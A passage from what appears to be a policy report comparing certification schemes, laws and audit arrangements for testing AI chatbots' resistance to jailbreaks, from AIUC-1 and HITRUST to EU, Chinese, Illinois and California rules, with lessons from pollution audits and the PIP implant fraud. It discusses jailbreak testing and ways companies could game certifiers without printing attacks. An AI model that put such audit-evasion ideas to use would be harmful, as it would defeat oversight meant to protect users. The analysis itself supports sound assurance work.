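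Even that calculation assumes that no attacks succeeded, and KPMG did not report that. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the firm, told CFO Dive that the tests identified no critical or major vulnerabilities, so they may have found minor ones. She also said, more carefully than many certificate holders do, that certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk.

aIQ Capture interviews KPMG's own professionals by voice to collect their expertise. An employee who jailbreaks it risks a disciplinary hearing, whereas a shop's chatbot is open to anyone with a browser. The KPMG result is therefore reasonable evidence about that agent in that job, but very little evidence about how a public chatbot with the same certificate would respond to jailbreak attempts.

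### One company, several roles

The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and earns money from insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms want repeat business.

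AIUC's founders reply that the insurance has the opposite effect. If AIUC certifies a weak agent, any losses the agent causes hurt AIUC, so AIUC, unlike the rating agencies, has a reason to test strictly. Kvist made a similar argument at the launch. He expected insurers to track where agents fail and require companies to take precautions, and he compared the expected discount for safer agents to the one drivers get for airbags. There is also a precedent in UL, the American safety-testing organisation, which Goldman's article describes as growing out of the insurance industry to test electrical appliances.

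The strength of the reply depends on how AIUC earns its insurance income. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and takes a commission, while a licensed partner, reportedly Beazley, issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC may also earn a second commission that rises when the policies produce fewer losses. The ordinary commission rewards AIUC for selling policies whether or not they lead to claims, so only the second falls when certified agents cause harm. A buyer who doesn't know how much AIUC earns from each can't tell which incentive is stronger.

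The reply also applies only to insured agents. A company can buy the certificate without the policy, and AIUC then pays nothing if the agent fails. Some jailbreaks also cause harm that never becomes a claim. If a chatbot gives a teenager advice on self-harm, for example, the advice may lead to a tragedy that nobody connects to the chatbot. A tester guided by expected claims would concentrate instead on failures that may lead to lawsuits, such as a sales agent leaking customer records.

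The insurer that pays the claims has a strong reason to examine AIUC's tests, a check the rating agencies did not face. However, an insurer that found the tests too weak could raise its prices or leave the arrangement without telling buyers why.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and says that certificates should inform an institution's own judgement, never replace it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1, because AIUC runs the technical tests and an attack it overlooks could work on every certified agent.

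On the evidence so far, the insurance income weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The simplest remedy would be to have an independent laboratory run the attacks or an outside accreditation body examine AIUC as a certifier. Publishing the number of applicants who fail would also help, because a certifier that never refuses anyone is hard to trust, whatever its source of income.

### The pairing with SOC 2

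In October 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in a combined offering. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026) reported on 19 October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

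SOC 2 and AIUC-1 fit together fairly well, because AIUC-1 requires testers to attack the chatbot, which SOC 2 does not. A buyer would learn from the SOC 2 report whether the company controls its updates, and from AIUC-1 whether the agent has recently been tested against attacks.

The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of a much older institution. It would answer the criticism about conflicts of interest only if somebody other than AIUC ran the attacks or decided who gets a certificate. Buyers should also check that a vendor holds both the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate, because a long-standing SOC 2 report is no evidence about jailbreaks, even if the vendor now mentions the two together.

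### STAR, UL Solutions and HITRUST

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs the STAR registry, where anyone can look up the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI services. Some entries contain only the company's own answers to a questionnaire, while others rely on outside audits. The registry already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when, on 30 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in the registry could add a trustmark if they also held an AIUC-1 certificate.

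A listing in STAR is therefore not evidence of jailbreak testing unless it includes the AIUC-1 mark. A listing with the mark gives buyers a convenient place to check a vendor's claim, but it doesn't involve a second test of the agent. The alliance is a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its display of the mark isn't a fully independent endorsement.

UL Solutions, the commercial testing company that grew out of the old UL, certifies products that contain AI. AI CERTs' *UL 3115* reports that UL issued a 69-page document, also called UL 3115, on 31 October 2025 and opened its certification service three days later. A certificate lasts three years, with annual surveillance. UL 3115 applies across industries and is meant for use alongside product-specific safety standards. American and Canadian standards bodies have listed joint work to turn it into a consensus standard.

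Yearly surveillance suits a machine with an AI controller better than it suits a chatbot, whose model may change several times between visits. A company that wanted to use UL 3115 as evidence of jailbreak resistance would have to show that the tests included jailbreaks and that UL repeated them each time the model changed.

HITRUST, an American organisation best known for security certificates in health care, introduced an AI security certification in late 2024. It adds up to 44 AI-specific requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments, which a company must also complete and whose certificates last one or two years. The requirements cover threats such as prompt injection and poisoned training data, and include security evaluations such as red-teaming. An outside assessor checks the company's evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work and issues the certificate.

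A HITRUST certificate can thus be evidence that a company has had its AI system tested with attacks and has protected the data around it. It doesn't give a buyer an attack success rate, and HITRUST's assessors check the company's testing but don't try to jailbreak the chatbot themselves. HITRUST also writes its own standard, approves the assessors and issues the certificates, so that part of the criticism of AIUC applies to HITRUST too. Unlike HITRUST, AIUC also runs the attacks and builds its insurance business on the results.

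### England's standards for AI in schools

The English standards for AI products in schools set requirements, but no body certifies products against them. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, sets out what AI products should do before schools and colleges consider them safe. It is mainly for suppliers, but schools can use it when choosing a product. The update added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

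The department expects products for both teachers and pupils to "offer robust protection against 'jailbreaking' by users trying to access prohibited material". Suppliers should also prevent unauthorised changes that could reprogram the product, and test new versions or models sufficiently before release.

The filtering standards, which cover products that pupils use, are more specific. Filters should work throughout a conversation and in several languages, and catch common misspellings and abbreviations. A supplier that tested only single messages in correct English would have poor evidence that its filter meets these standards. Products should also alert a local supervisor when a pupil reaches or tries to reach harmful material, so that a teacher can speak to a pupil who keeps trying. Most public chatbots lack this safeguard.

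The department asks for more than AIUC in one respect, because it expects protection that works, whereas AIUC, in B001, mainly expects a programme of tests and repairs. But the department sets no numerical threshold for "robust", so one supplier could declare that it meets the standard when 1% of attacks succeed and another when 20% do.

Suppliers check their own compliance, and the department makes those who work directly with schools responsible for assurance, even where a company further up the supply chain has to meet the standard. A small firm that rents its model is answerable for safeguards it may not control. Teachmate (2026), whose platform has over 380,000 users in education, published a table of how it meets each standard. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this is a declaration rather than a certificate. Teachmate's chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the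 department on developing the standards. Their experience probably made the standards more practical, and they know the requirements well, but schools still have to rely on the supplier's own account of its compliance.

The government was considering a consultation on a certification scheme for generative AI in education, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. In the meantime, schools can ask for the test results behind a supplier's declaration, since the department expects suppliers to support their claims with robust and transparent evidence. Few schools have anyone who could judge those results. The department could help by commissioning a shared attack test of the most widely used products. At the McGill team's price of ten cents per attack, the test would cost less than most schools spend on textbooks.

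### The schemes compared

| Scheme and owner | What it covers | Are jailbreaks tested? | How long it lasts | What can end it early | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO and IEC; separate certifiers issue certificates) | How an organisation manages its AI | Only if the company's own procedures include it | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance | Unresolved failures of the management system, or refusal of an audit | That attacks on the chatbot fail |
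| AIUC-1 (AIUC) | A chosen AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, by AIUC, at least every quarter | 12 months | A missed quarterly test; no published procedure for a failed one | The attack success rate, or the resistance of a model introduced since the last test |
| STAR (Cloud Security Alliance) | A company's published controls and certificates | Only through an AIUC-1 certificate | Depends on the certificate listed | Loss of that certificate | Anything beyond the evidence in the entry |
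| UL 3115 (UL Solutions) | A product that contains AI | Depends on the product and test plan | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Failed surveillance | Resistance after a change of model between visits |
| AI security certification (HITRUST) | Security controls around an AI system | Assessors check the company's own evaluations | One or two years | Loss of the underlying HITRUST certificate | The attack success rate |
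| Schools standards (Department for Education, England) | AI products for schools and colleges | Suppliers are responsible for their own tests | No certificate, so no term | No certificate to withdraw | That anyone except the supplier has checked |

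## Audits and conformity assessments required by law

Several of the laws described here require somebody to assess AI, and a company may be tempted to advertise that assessment as a safety certificate, but none of them would certify an ordinary shop's chatbot as resistant to jailbreaks. The EU regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. Illinois will require audits of the companies that build the largest models, and California will require audits for companion chatbots that children use. China applies a test with numerical pass marks to public generative AI services.

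| Law | Who assesses what | How often | After a change | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider checks its own system; sometimes an outside body does | Before sale; outside bodies' certificates last up to four or five years | New assessment after a substantial modification | A declaration and CE marking; a certificate only from an outside body |
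| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer tests its own model | Throughout the model's life | The developer updates its risk assessment | No certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor checks a large developer against the law and its own published plan | Yearly from 2028 | A new public report, but no new audit | A signed audit report |
| California SB 1119 | The operator assesses risks to children; an independent auditor checks its compliance | Every two years, starting by 2029 | A new risk assessment, and an audit if the risk to children has risen | An audit report, mostly confidential |
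| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider, or a firm it hires, tests the service's answers and refusals | Before registration | A new assessment after an important update | A registration number |

### Why most chatbots escape the EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its intended purpose. It lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and marking exams, and also covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. A chatbot that answers questions about deliveries falls into neither category, even if it is easy to jailbreak. If a company used the same chatbot to rank job applicants, it would probably become high-risk without any change to the model.

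Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement is directly relevant to jailbreaks because the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself, then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. An outside assessor, called a notified body, is needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already require outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

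A notified body's certificate is the nearest thing in EU AI law to a safety certificate. It lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications, much as under the FDA's change control plans. Replacing the underlying model, as the company in the example did in June, very likely would.

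Between assessments, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance and report serious incidents. The Act does not set a schedule for trying new attacks, so a provider could follow its monitoring plan and still not discover a new jailbreak before it is reported in the news.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed them. The package entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier-than-expected burden to late technical standards and to member states' slowness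 in setting up bodies to assess conformity. Even a company with a high-risk chatbot would therefore struggle to get a meaningful EU certificate in December 2026.

The Act still requires an ordinary chatbot to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. The developer of the underlying model has had separate obligations since August 2025. All developers of general-purpose models must give technical information to companies that build on their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer of such a model must also test it with attacks, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

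A business that rents such a model benefits from this testing but receives no certificate to pass on to its customers. The developer's tests also concern large-scale harms and do not cover the business's own chatbot.

### An EU ban that depends on resisting jailbreaks

According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the Omnibus's new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans come much closer to a legal requirement for jailbreak resistance, and they apply whether or not a system has a high-risk use.

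A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for this purpose. According to the recitals, which guide the law's interpretation, a provider also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when people try to get around them in foreseeable ways "without significant technical modification".

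That description seems to cover a jailbreak that anyone can type into a chat window, but probably not retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals. The provider must also take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system when it observes a successful circumvention or somebody reports one. In effect, the provider must keep fixing jailbreaks, but only for these two kinds of content.

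The law sets no maximum attack success rate and requires no outside audit. But a provider that has to show its safeguards work "demonstrably" will want recent test results, because the state of the art changes. According to the recitals, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance, provided national law allows it. The McGill researchers left this material out of their audit for legal reasons, so the harm that the law treats most strictly may be one of the hardest to test independently.

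### Numerical pass marks in China

China has the clearest numerical test, in GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard sets out what that assessment should examine.

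| What the test checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers, across 31 kinds of risk | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The standard rightly limits refusals of harmless questions as well as harmful answers, whereas AIUC-1 and the English schools standards do not limit such refusals. Its pass marks are also fixed in advance.

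However, the pass marks are low for a claim about jailbreak resistance. A service can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Because the sample is small, a service that wrongly answers 7% of such questions would still pass by chance about one time in ten.

The provider builds the bank of test questions, so the pass marks do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts. Some of the 31 risks are political, including content that violates "core socialist values", so a high score partly measures how well the service censors. Registered services display a registration number, which a user could easily mistake for a safety certificate, but it shows only that the provider completed the process.

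### Illinois checks developers against their own plans

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, sets no pass mark. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin a year later.

The details below come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed during the bill's passage. The audits apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The company in the example, which rents its model, is far from meeting this definition.

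Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. An independent auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that contains these duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

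The developer writes the framework it must follow. Suppose one developer promises that experts will spend 200 hours looking for universal jailbreaks before each release, and another promises only to run a fixed list of old attacks. If both keep their promises, both can get a clean audit, although the first has much better evidence about its safeguards. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

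The frameworks must still cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work. They are also public, so a researcher or rival can point out that one developer tests far less than another. An auditor can catch a developer that publishes an impressive plan but quietly skips the expensive parts. No outsider could detect that omission by attacking the chatbot.

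A developer must publish a report, with summaries of the risk assessments, at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model. The release doesn't require a new audit, so an auditor might not examine a model released in February until the following year. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, which leaves that judgement largely to the developer.

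The lead auditor signs the audit report to certify "the results of the audit", which means the auditor's findings and not the model itself. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so officials may be unable to check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

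### Can anyone audit without a recognised standard?

The trade association NetChoice opposed the audits before the bill passed. In NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), its vice president Amy Bos argued that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models, and no organization certifies the auditors. Companies would therefore face large fines, she argued, for failing to buy a service that nobody can properly provide. NetChoice asked legislators to drop the requirement, or at least to first study whether the necessary standards and auditors could exist by 2028.

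The objection is weaker than it looks because the Illinois auditor has to check records and conduct: whether a developer published its framework, ran the assessments it promised and reviewed the results before release. Auditors do this kind of checking in many industries, and the statute and the framework set out the requirements. Cooley, another law firm, compares the law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires independent audits of how the largest online platforms manage risks. Developers also have about 18 months from the signing of the law to prepare, and a legal duty to buy audits gives auditors a reason to develop methods they would otherwise postpone.

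NetChoice's point is much stronger when an auditor has to decide whether safeguards work. Without an agreed method, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Illinois law mostly avoids this problem by having auditors check compliance, which makes the audits feasible in 2028 but limits what they can establish. Delaying even these narrower audits until there are agreed standards would be a mistake, but it would be a worse mistake to read a clean report as a finding that the model resists jailbreaks.

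### California's audits of companion chatbots

Of the laws discussed here, California's SB 1119 comes closest to regulating what a chatbot says to its users. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. California's existing definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so the shop's chatbot would again not be covered. Most of the duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots.

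From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. It must summarise its test results for each type of harm and name the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This rule is sensible for jailbreaks because developers can prepare for a published list of attacks.

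The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, simulating romantic interest or claiming to be human, among other things. This list does not mention jailbreaks, so a court might have to decide whether measures were reasonable if they worked on ordinary messages but failed when a 15-year-old copied a jailbreak from a video.

Existing chatbots need an independent audit by 1 January 2029, and chatbots launched after that date need one before release. A new audit is due every two years, and before a substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The last rule is stricter than anything in Illinois, but its weakness is that an operator that finds no increase in risk does not need the audit. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, although these smaller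 companies may have the weakest safeguards.

The auditor describes the operator's policies and controls and documents the tests of its protective measures, but doesn't have to attack the chatbot. The operator sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and writes a shorter one for its website. Parents will have to rely on the shorter one, because the Attorney General can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

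The final text contains two versions of the audit section. The version that requires the lead auditor to sign the results under penalty of perjury applies only if a companion bill, AB 1405, fails to become law in time. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September, so the version without the perjury clause should apply. That version also omits the rules on auditors' independence, because AB 1405 contains its own for auditors who register with the state.

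AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 1 January 2029, but the first audits are due on or before that day. An operator could therefore have its first audit done in 2028 by a firm that has not registered and is not yet subject to the detailed independence rules. SB 1119 still requires the auditor to be an independent third party, but these first audits may be less reliable than later ones.

### Proposals for licensed verifiers

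Illinois leaves developers to find a competent auditor. The government could instead license auditors and judge their methods in advance. The most ambitious version of this approach is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license "independent verification organizations", and large frontier developers would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that.

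These verifiers would check whether a developer follows its own plan, and also whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could follow a weak plan perfectly and still receive a bad report. But under this definition, verifiers would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and no audit method can settle that. NetChoice's objection about missing standards is stronger here than in Illinois, although the draft does create an agency to write such standards.

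The draft also deals better than the enacted American laws with results that go out of date. If a verifier finds that new information, new capabilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable result, it would have to tell the Center within seven days. The developer would then have seven days to respond and include the verifier's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Center could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial modification. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if advances in technology had made its methods obsolete, which could happen if the verifier kept using last year's attacks.

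The audit provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. For the same period, the draft would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but they could still regulate deployed systems. California's law on companion chatbots would probably survive. The Illinois audits are more likely to be blocked, because they cover how developers build models as well as how they release them.

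Virginia has chosen to study a system of independent verification organisations first. Its SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate the system's feasibility and likely effects, according to DLA Piper. NetChoice wanted a similar study in Illinois. Such a study costs little and does not commit the state to anything, but it gives auditors no experience.

California has already enacted a voluntary version, SB 813, which does not require developers to hire a verifier. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a company would be wrong to advertise its chatbot as "California-approved" because a designated verifier had audited it.

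### Should a certificate protect its holder?

Legislators can give an audit or certificate different amounts of legal weight. A court may consider it as evidence. A law can go further and presume that the holder complied with its duties unless someone proves otherwise, or further still and protect the holder from lawsuits altogether.

Under California's SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Earlier versions of the bill were more generous to developers. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises one in which private bodies would certify AI systems, and a legal framework might ultimately have protected developers in civil cases involving their certified models.

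In the EU, a provider whose high-risk system follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Similarly, a developer can be deemed to comply with the Illinois Act, including on independent audits, by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent. Both provisions concern compliance with the regulator's rules. Under the Illinois Act, nobody is relieved of duties under other laws, so an injured person could still sue for negligence.

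The argument for stronger protection starts with companies' incentives. A demanding audit is expensive, and Cooley warns that its report may become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. A company that looks hard for jailbreaks and records what it finds could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Protection would correct this and make voluntary certification attractive to firms that now have little reason to pay for it. It would also give companies some legal certainty, since a jury that sees one terrible conversation may struggle to accept that even a careful company can't prevent every jailbreak.

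Immunity from lawsuits, however, leaves the injured person to bear the loss. If a chatbot talks a teenager through a method of self-harm, the injury is just as serious when the chatbot is certified. Immunity would also encourage lenient testing. A buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe has some reason to prefer a strict test, but a company that wants protection from lawsuits will look for the easiest test that qualifies. Certifiers would then have to be lenient to earn their fees, unless the government policed them closely.

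The federal draft would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity is reasonable because few audit firms could survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, and without some limit, competent ones might refuse the work. The draft gives developers no such immunity. If Congress later added it, the two protections together might leave a victim with nobody to sue over a careless test.

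Jailbreak results are an especially poor basis for legal immunity because they are narrow and quickly go out of date. A certificate showing that a system resisted English-language attacks in March is no reason to dismiss a claim about a French conversation in July. The certificate may still be good evidence that the company was careful in March, and a court can consider it without a special rule.

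For now, California's evidence rule seems the best of these options. It lets a careful company benefit from its audit and lets the injured person show that the audit was weak, narrow or old. Its drawback is that a company can't know beforehand how much weight a court will give its certificate, so some will decide that the audit isn't worth buying.

A presumption might become reasonable once certifiers have agreed on methods and have a record of refusing certificates to systems that fail. It should cover only the version, harms and attackers named in the certificate, and it should end when the system changes or the company learns of a jailbreak that works. If the company in the example had held such a certificate from March, the presumption would have helped it in a lawsuit over a conversation in April, but not in one over a conversation in July, after the model had changed.

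## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

The company under audit usually hires and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls what outsiders may read. Even the Illinois law lets large developers choose their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract, so a client can influence the result without asking anyone to lie.

### How a client can shape the result

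Suppose the company in the example has a chatbot close to the pass mark, with a 30% chance of passing any one tester's audit. If the company hires five testers to audit it independently and shows customers only the best report, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of having a pass to show, even if all five testers work honestly.

Industry practice gives developers much of this freedom. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer judges which those are. This is a sensible way to buy expert advice but a weak check on a developer that would rather not know about problems, because it can call the assessors in too late to delay a release.

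Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small organisations that depend financially on the companies they evaluate. If all clients pay the same, an assessor with 20 clients risks 5% of its income by failing one of them, while an assessor with two clients risks half.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since the McGill researchers attacked four chatbots without being a vendor for any company. But testers who are independent in this way have less access, because they get only a customer account.

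Auditors can reply that they have reputations to protect, since a firm that passes weak chatbots will lose its value to clients once those chatbots fail in public. This argument works best where failures are visible and buyers choose the auditor, but many jailbreaks go unnoticed and the seller chooses the auditor. The dispute over AIUC's several roles is partly about whether insurance losses can discipline auditors where reputation does not.

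### An experiment with pollution auditors

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants.

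They selected about half the plants at random and changed the audit system for those plants only:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

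Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The true share was about 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors had invented them.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Better auditors replacing worse ones therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

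The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, even though the experiment had not changed the legal limits. The reduction was modest beside the large differences between plants and came mainly from the worst polluters.

### What carries over to chatbots

The plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The Gujarat result would only partly support an AI scheme that paid testers from a central pool but never rechecked their work.

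Rechecking is also the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. In a jailbreak test, a second judge can do something comparable by re-marking the stored answers. If a tester wrongly cleared 20 of 500 answers, a judge who re-marked a random 50 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error. This check would take a day or two and would deter crude cheating.

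Checking how the 500 answers were marked would not catch a tester who avoided the promising attacks, because the marks would all be correct. Only a second team of attackers could expose that. If the second team broke the chatbot, the first might have been dishonest, unlucky or less skilled, so cutting its pay as though it had falsified results would sometimes punish honest people. Paying a bonus for each confirmed jailbreak, scaled by severity, seems fairer, because a tester can prove that an attack worked, but nobody can prove that a tester who found nothing tried hard.

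Random assignment requires enough competent, interchangeable auditors. That is plausible for shop chatbots, which are numerous and fairly similar, but much less so for frontier models. Few companies build these models, few teams have the skill to audit them, and a developer has good reason to refuse a stranger access to model internals. For frontier models, a government body could draw the auditor from a short list of teams that had already passed security checks.

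The fall in pollution may be harder to reproduce with AI than the gain in honest reporting. Plants presumably cleaned up because truthful reports reached a regulator that could punish them. A shop whose chatbot fails a voluntary audit loses a certificate, and if its customers never ask for one, the shop may not fix the chatbot.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse, which would provide accreditation, funding and independence for evaluators, resembles the Gujarat pool. Its independence would depend heavily on its funding. If companies contributed voluntarily, the largest could threaten to leave after a bad report, so a compulsory levy would protect evaluators better.

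### PIP and the limits of surveillance

Better incentives for auditors don't stop a client from deceiving them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body responsible for assessing PIP's quality system and monitored the company for years. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

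A patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2017. According to the facts before the court, the certifier had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never examined its business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the industrial silicone. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply.

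The PIP certificate came with the ongoing surveillance that a one-time jailbreak audit lacks, but the auditors saw only what the company chose to show them. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

A chatbot company could deceive a certifier in a similar way by giving testers a stricter version than customers use. A surprise test is much cheaper for a chatbot than for a factory, because testers need only ordinary accounts. Suppose none of 500 attacks succeeds in the announced test, but ten of the same 500 succeed through customer accounts a week later. If the two versions were equally resistant, all ten successes would fall in the second test only about one time in 1,000, so the certifier should demand an explanation. The model provider's bill, the equivalent of PIP's invoices, should show which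 models the company has been paying for.

### Who is qualified to test

An independent tester is useful to a buyer only if it can find weaknesses. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view and the difficulty of finding enough qualified people. Chiodo's standard makes sense for an audit of a whole developer. A narrow jailbreak test needs fewer roles, but it still needs skilled attackers, speakers of the relevant languages, and someone who can tell whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous or nonsense.

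The UK government considered three ways to help buyers identify competent auditors. The table describes them and their main weaknesses.

| Who or what gets the certificate | What a buyer learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An individual auditor | The person has the required training or knowledge | The employer allows too little time, or a client applies pressure |
| An assurance process | The auditor has a recognised method | Unskilled people apply it, or attackers move past it |
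| An auditing firm | The firm has competent staff and suitable procedures | The firm sends its weakest team, or agrees to a narrow scope |

The UK technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party assurance firms were a relatively small part of that market. The government chose to begin with individuals. The law firm Burges Salmon says that certifying processes and accrediting firms remained longer-term goals, and describes the plan as a way to raise quality in stages without too much red tape.

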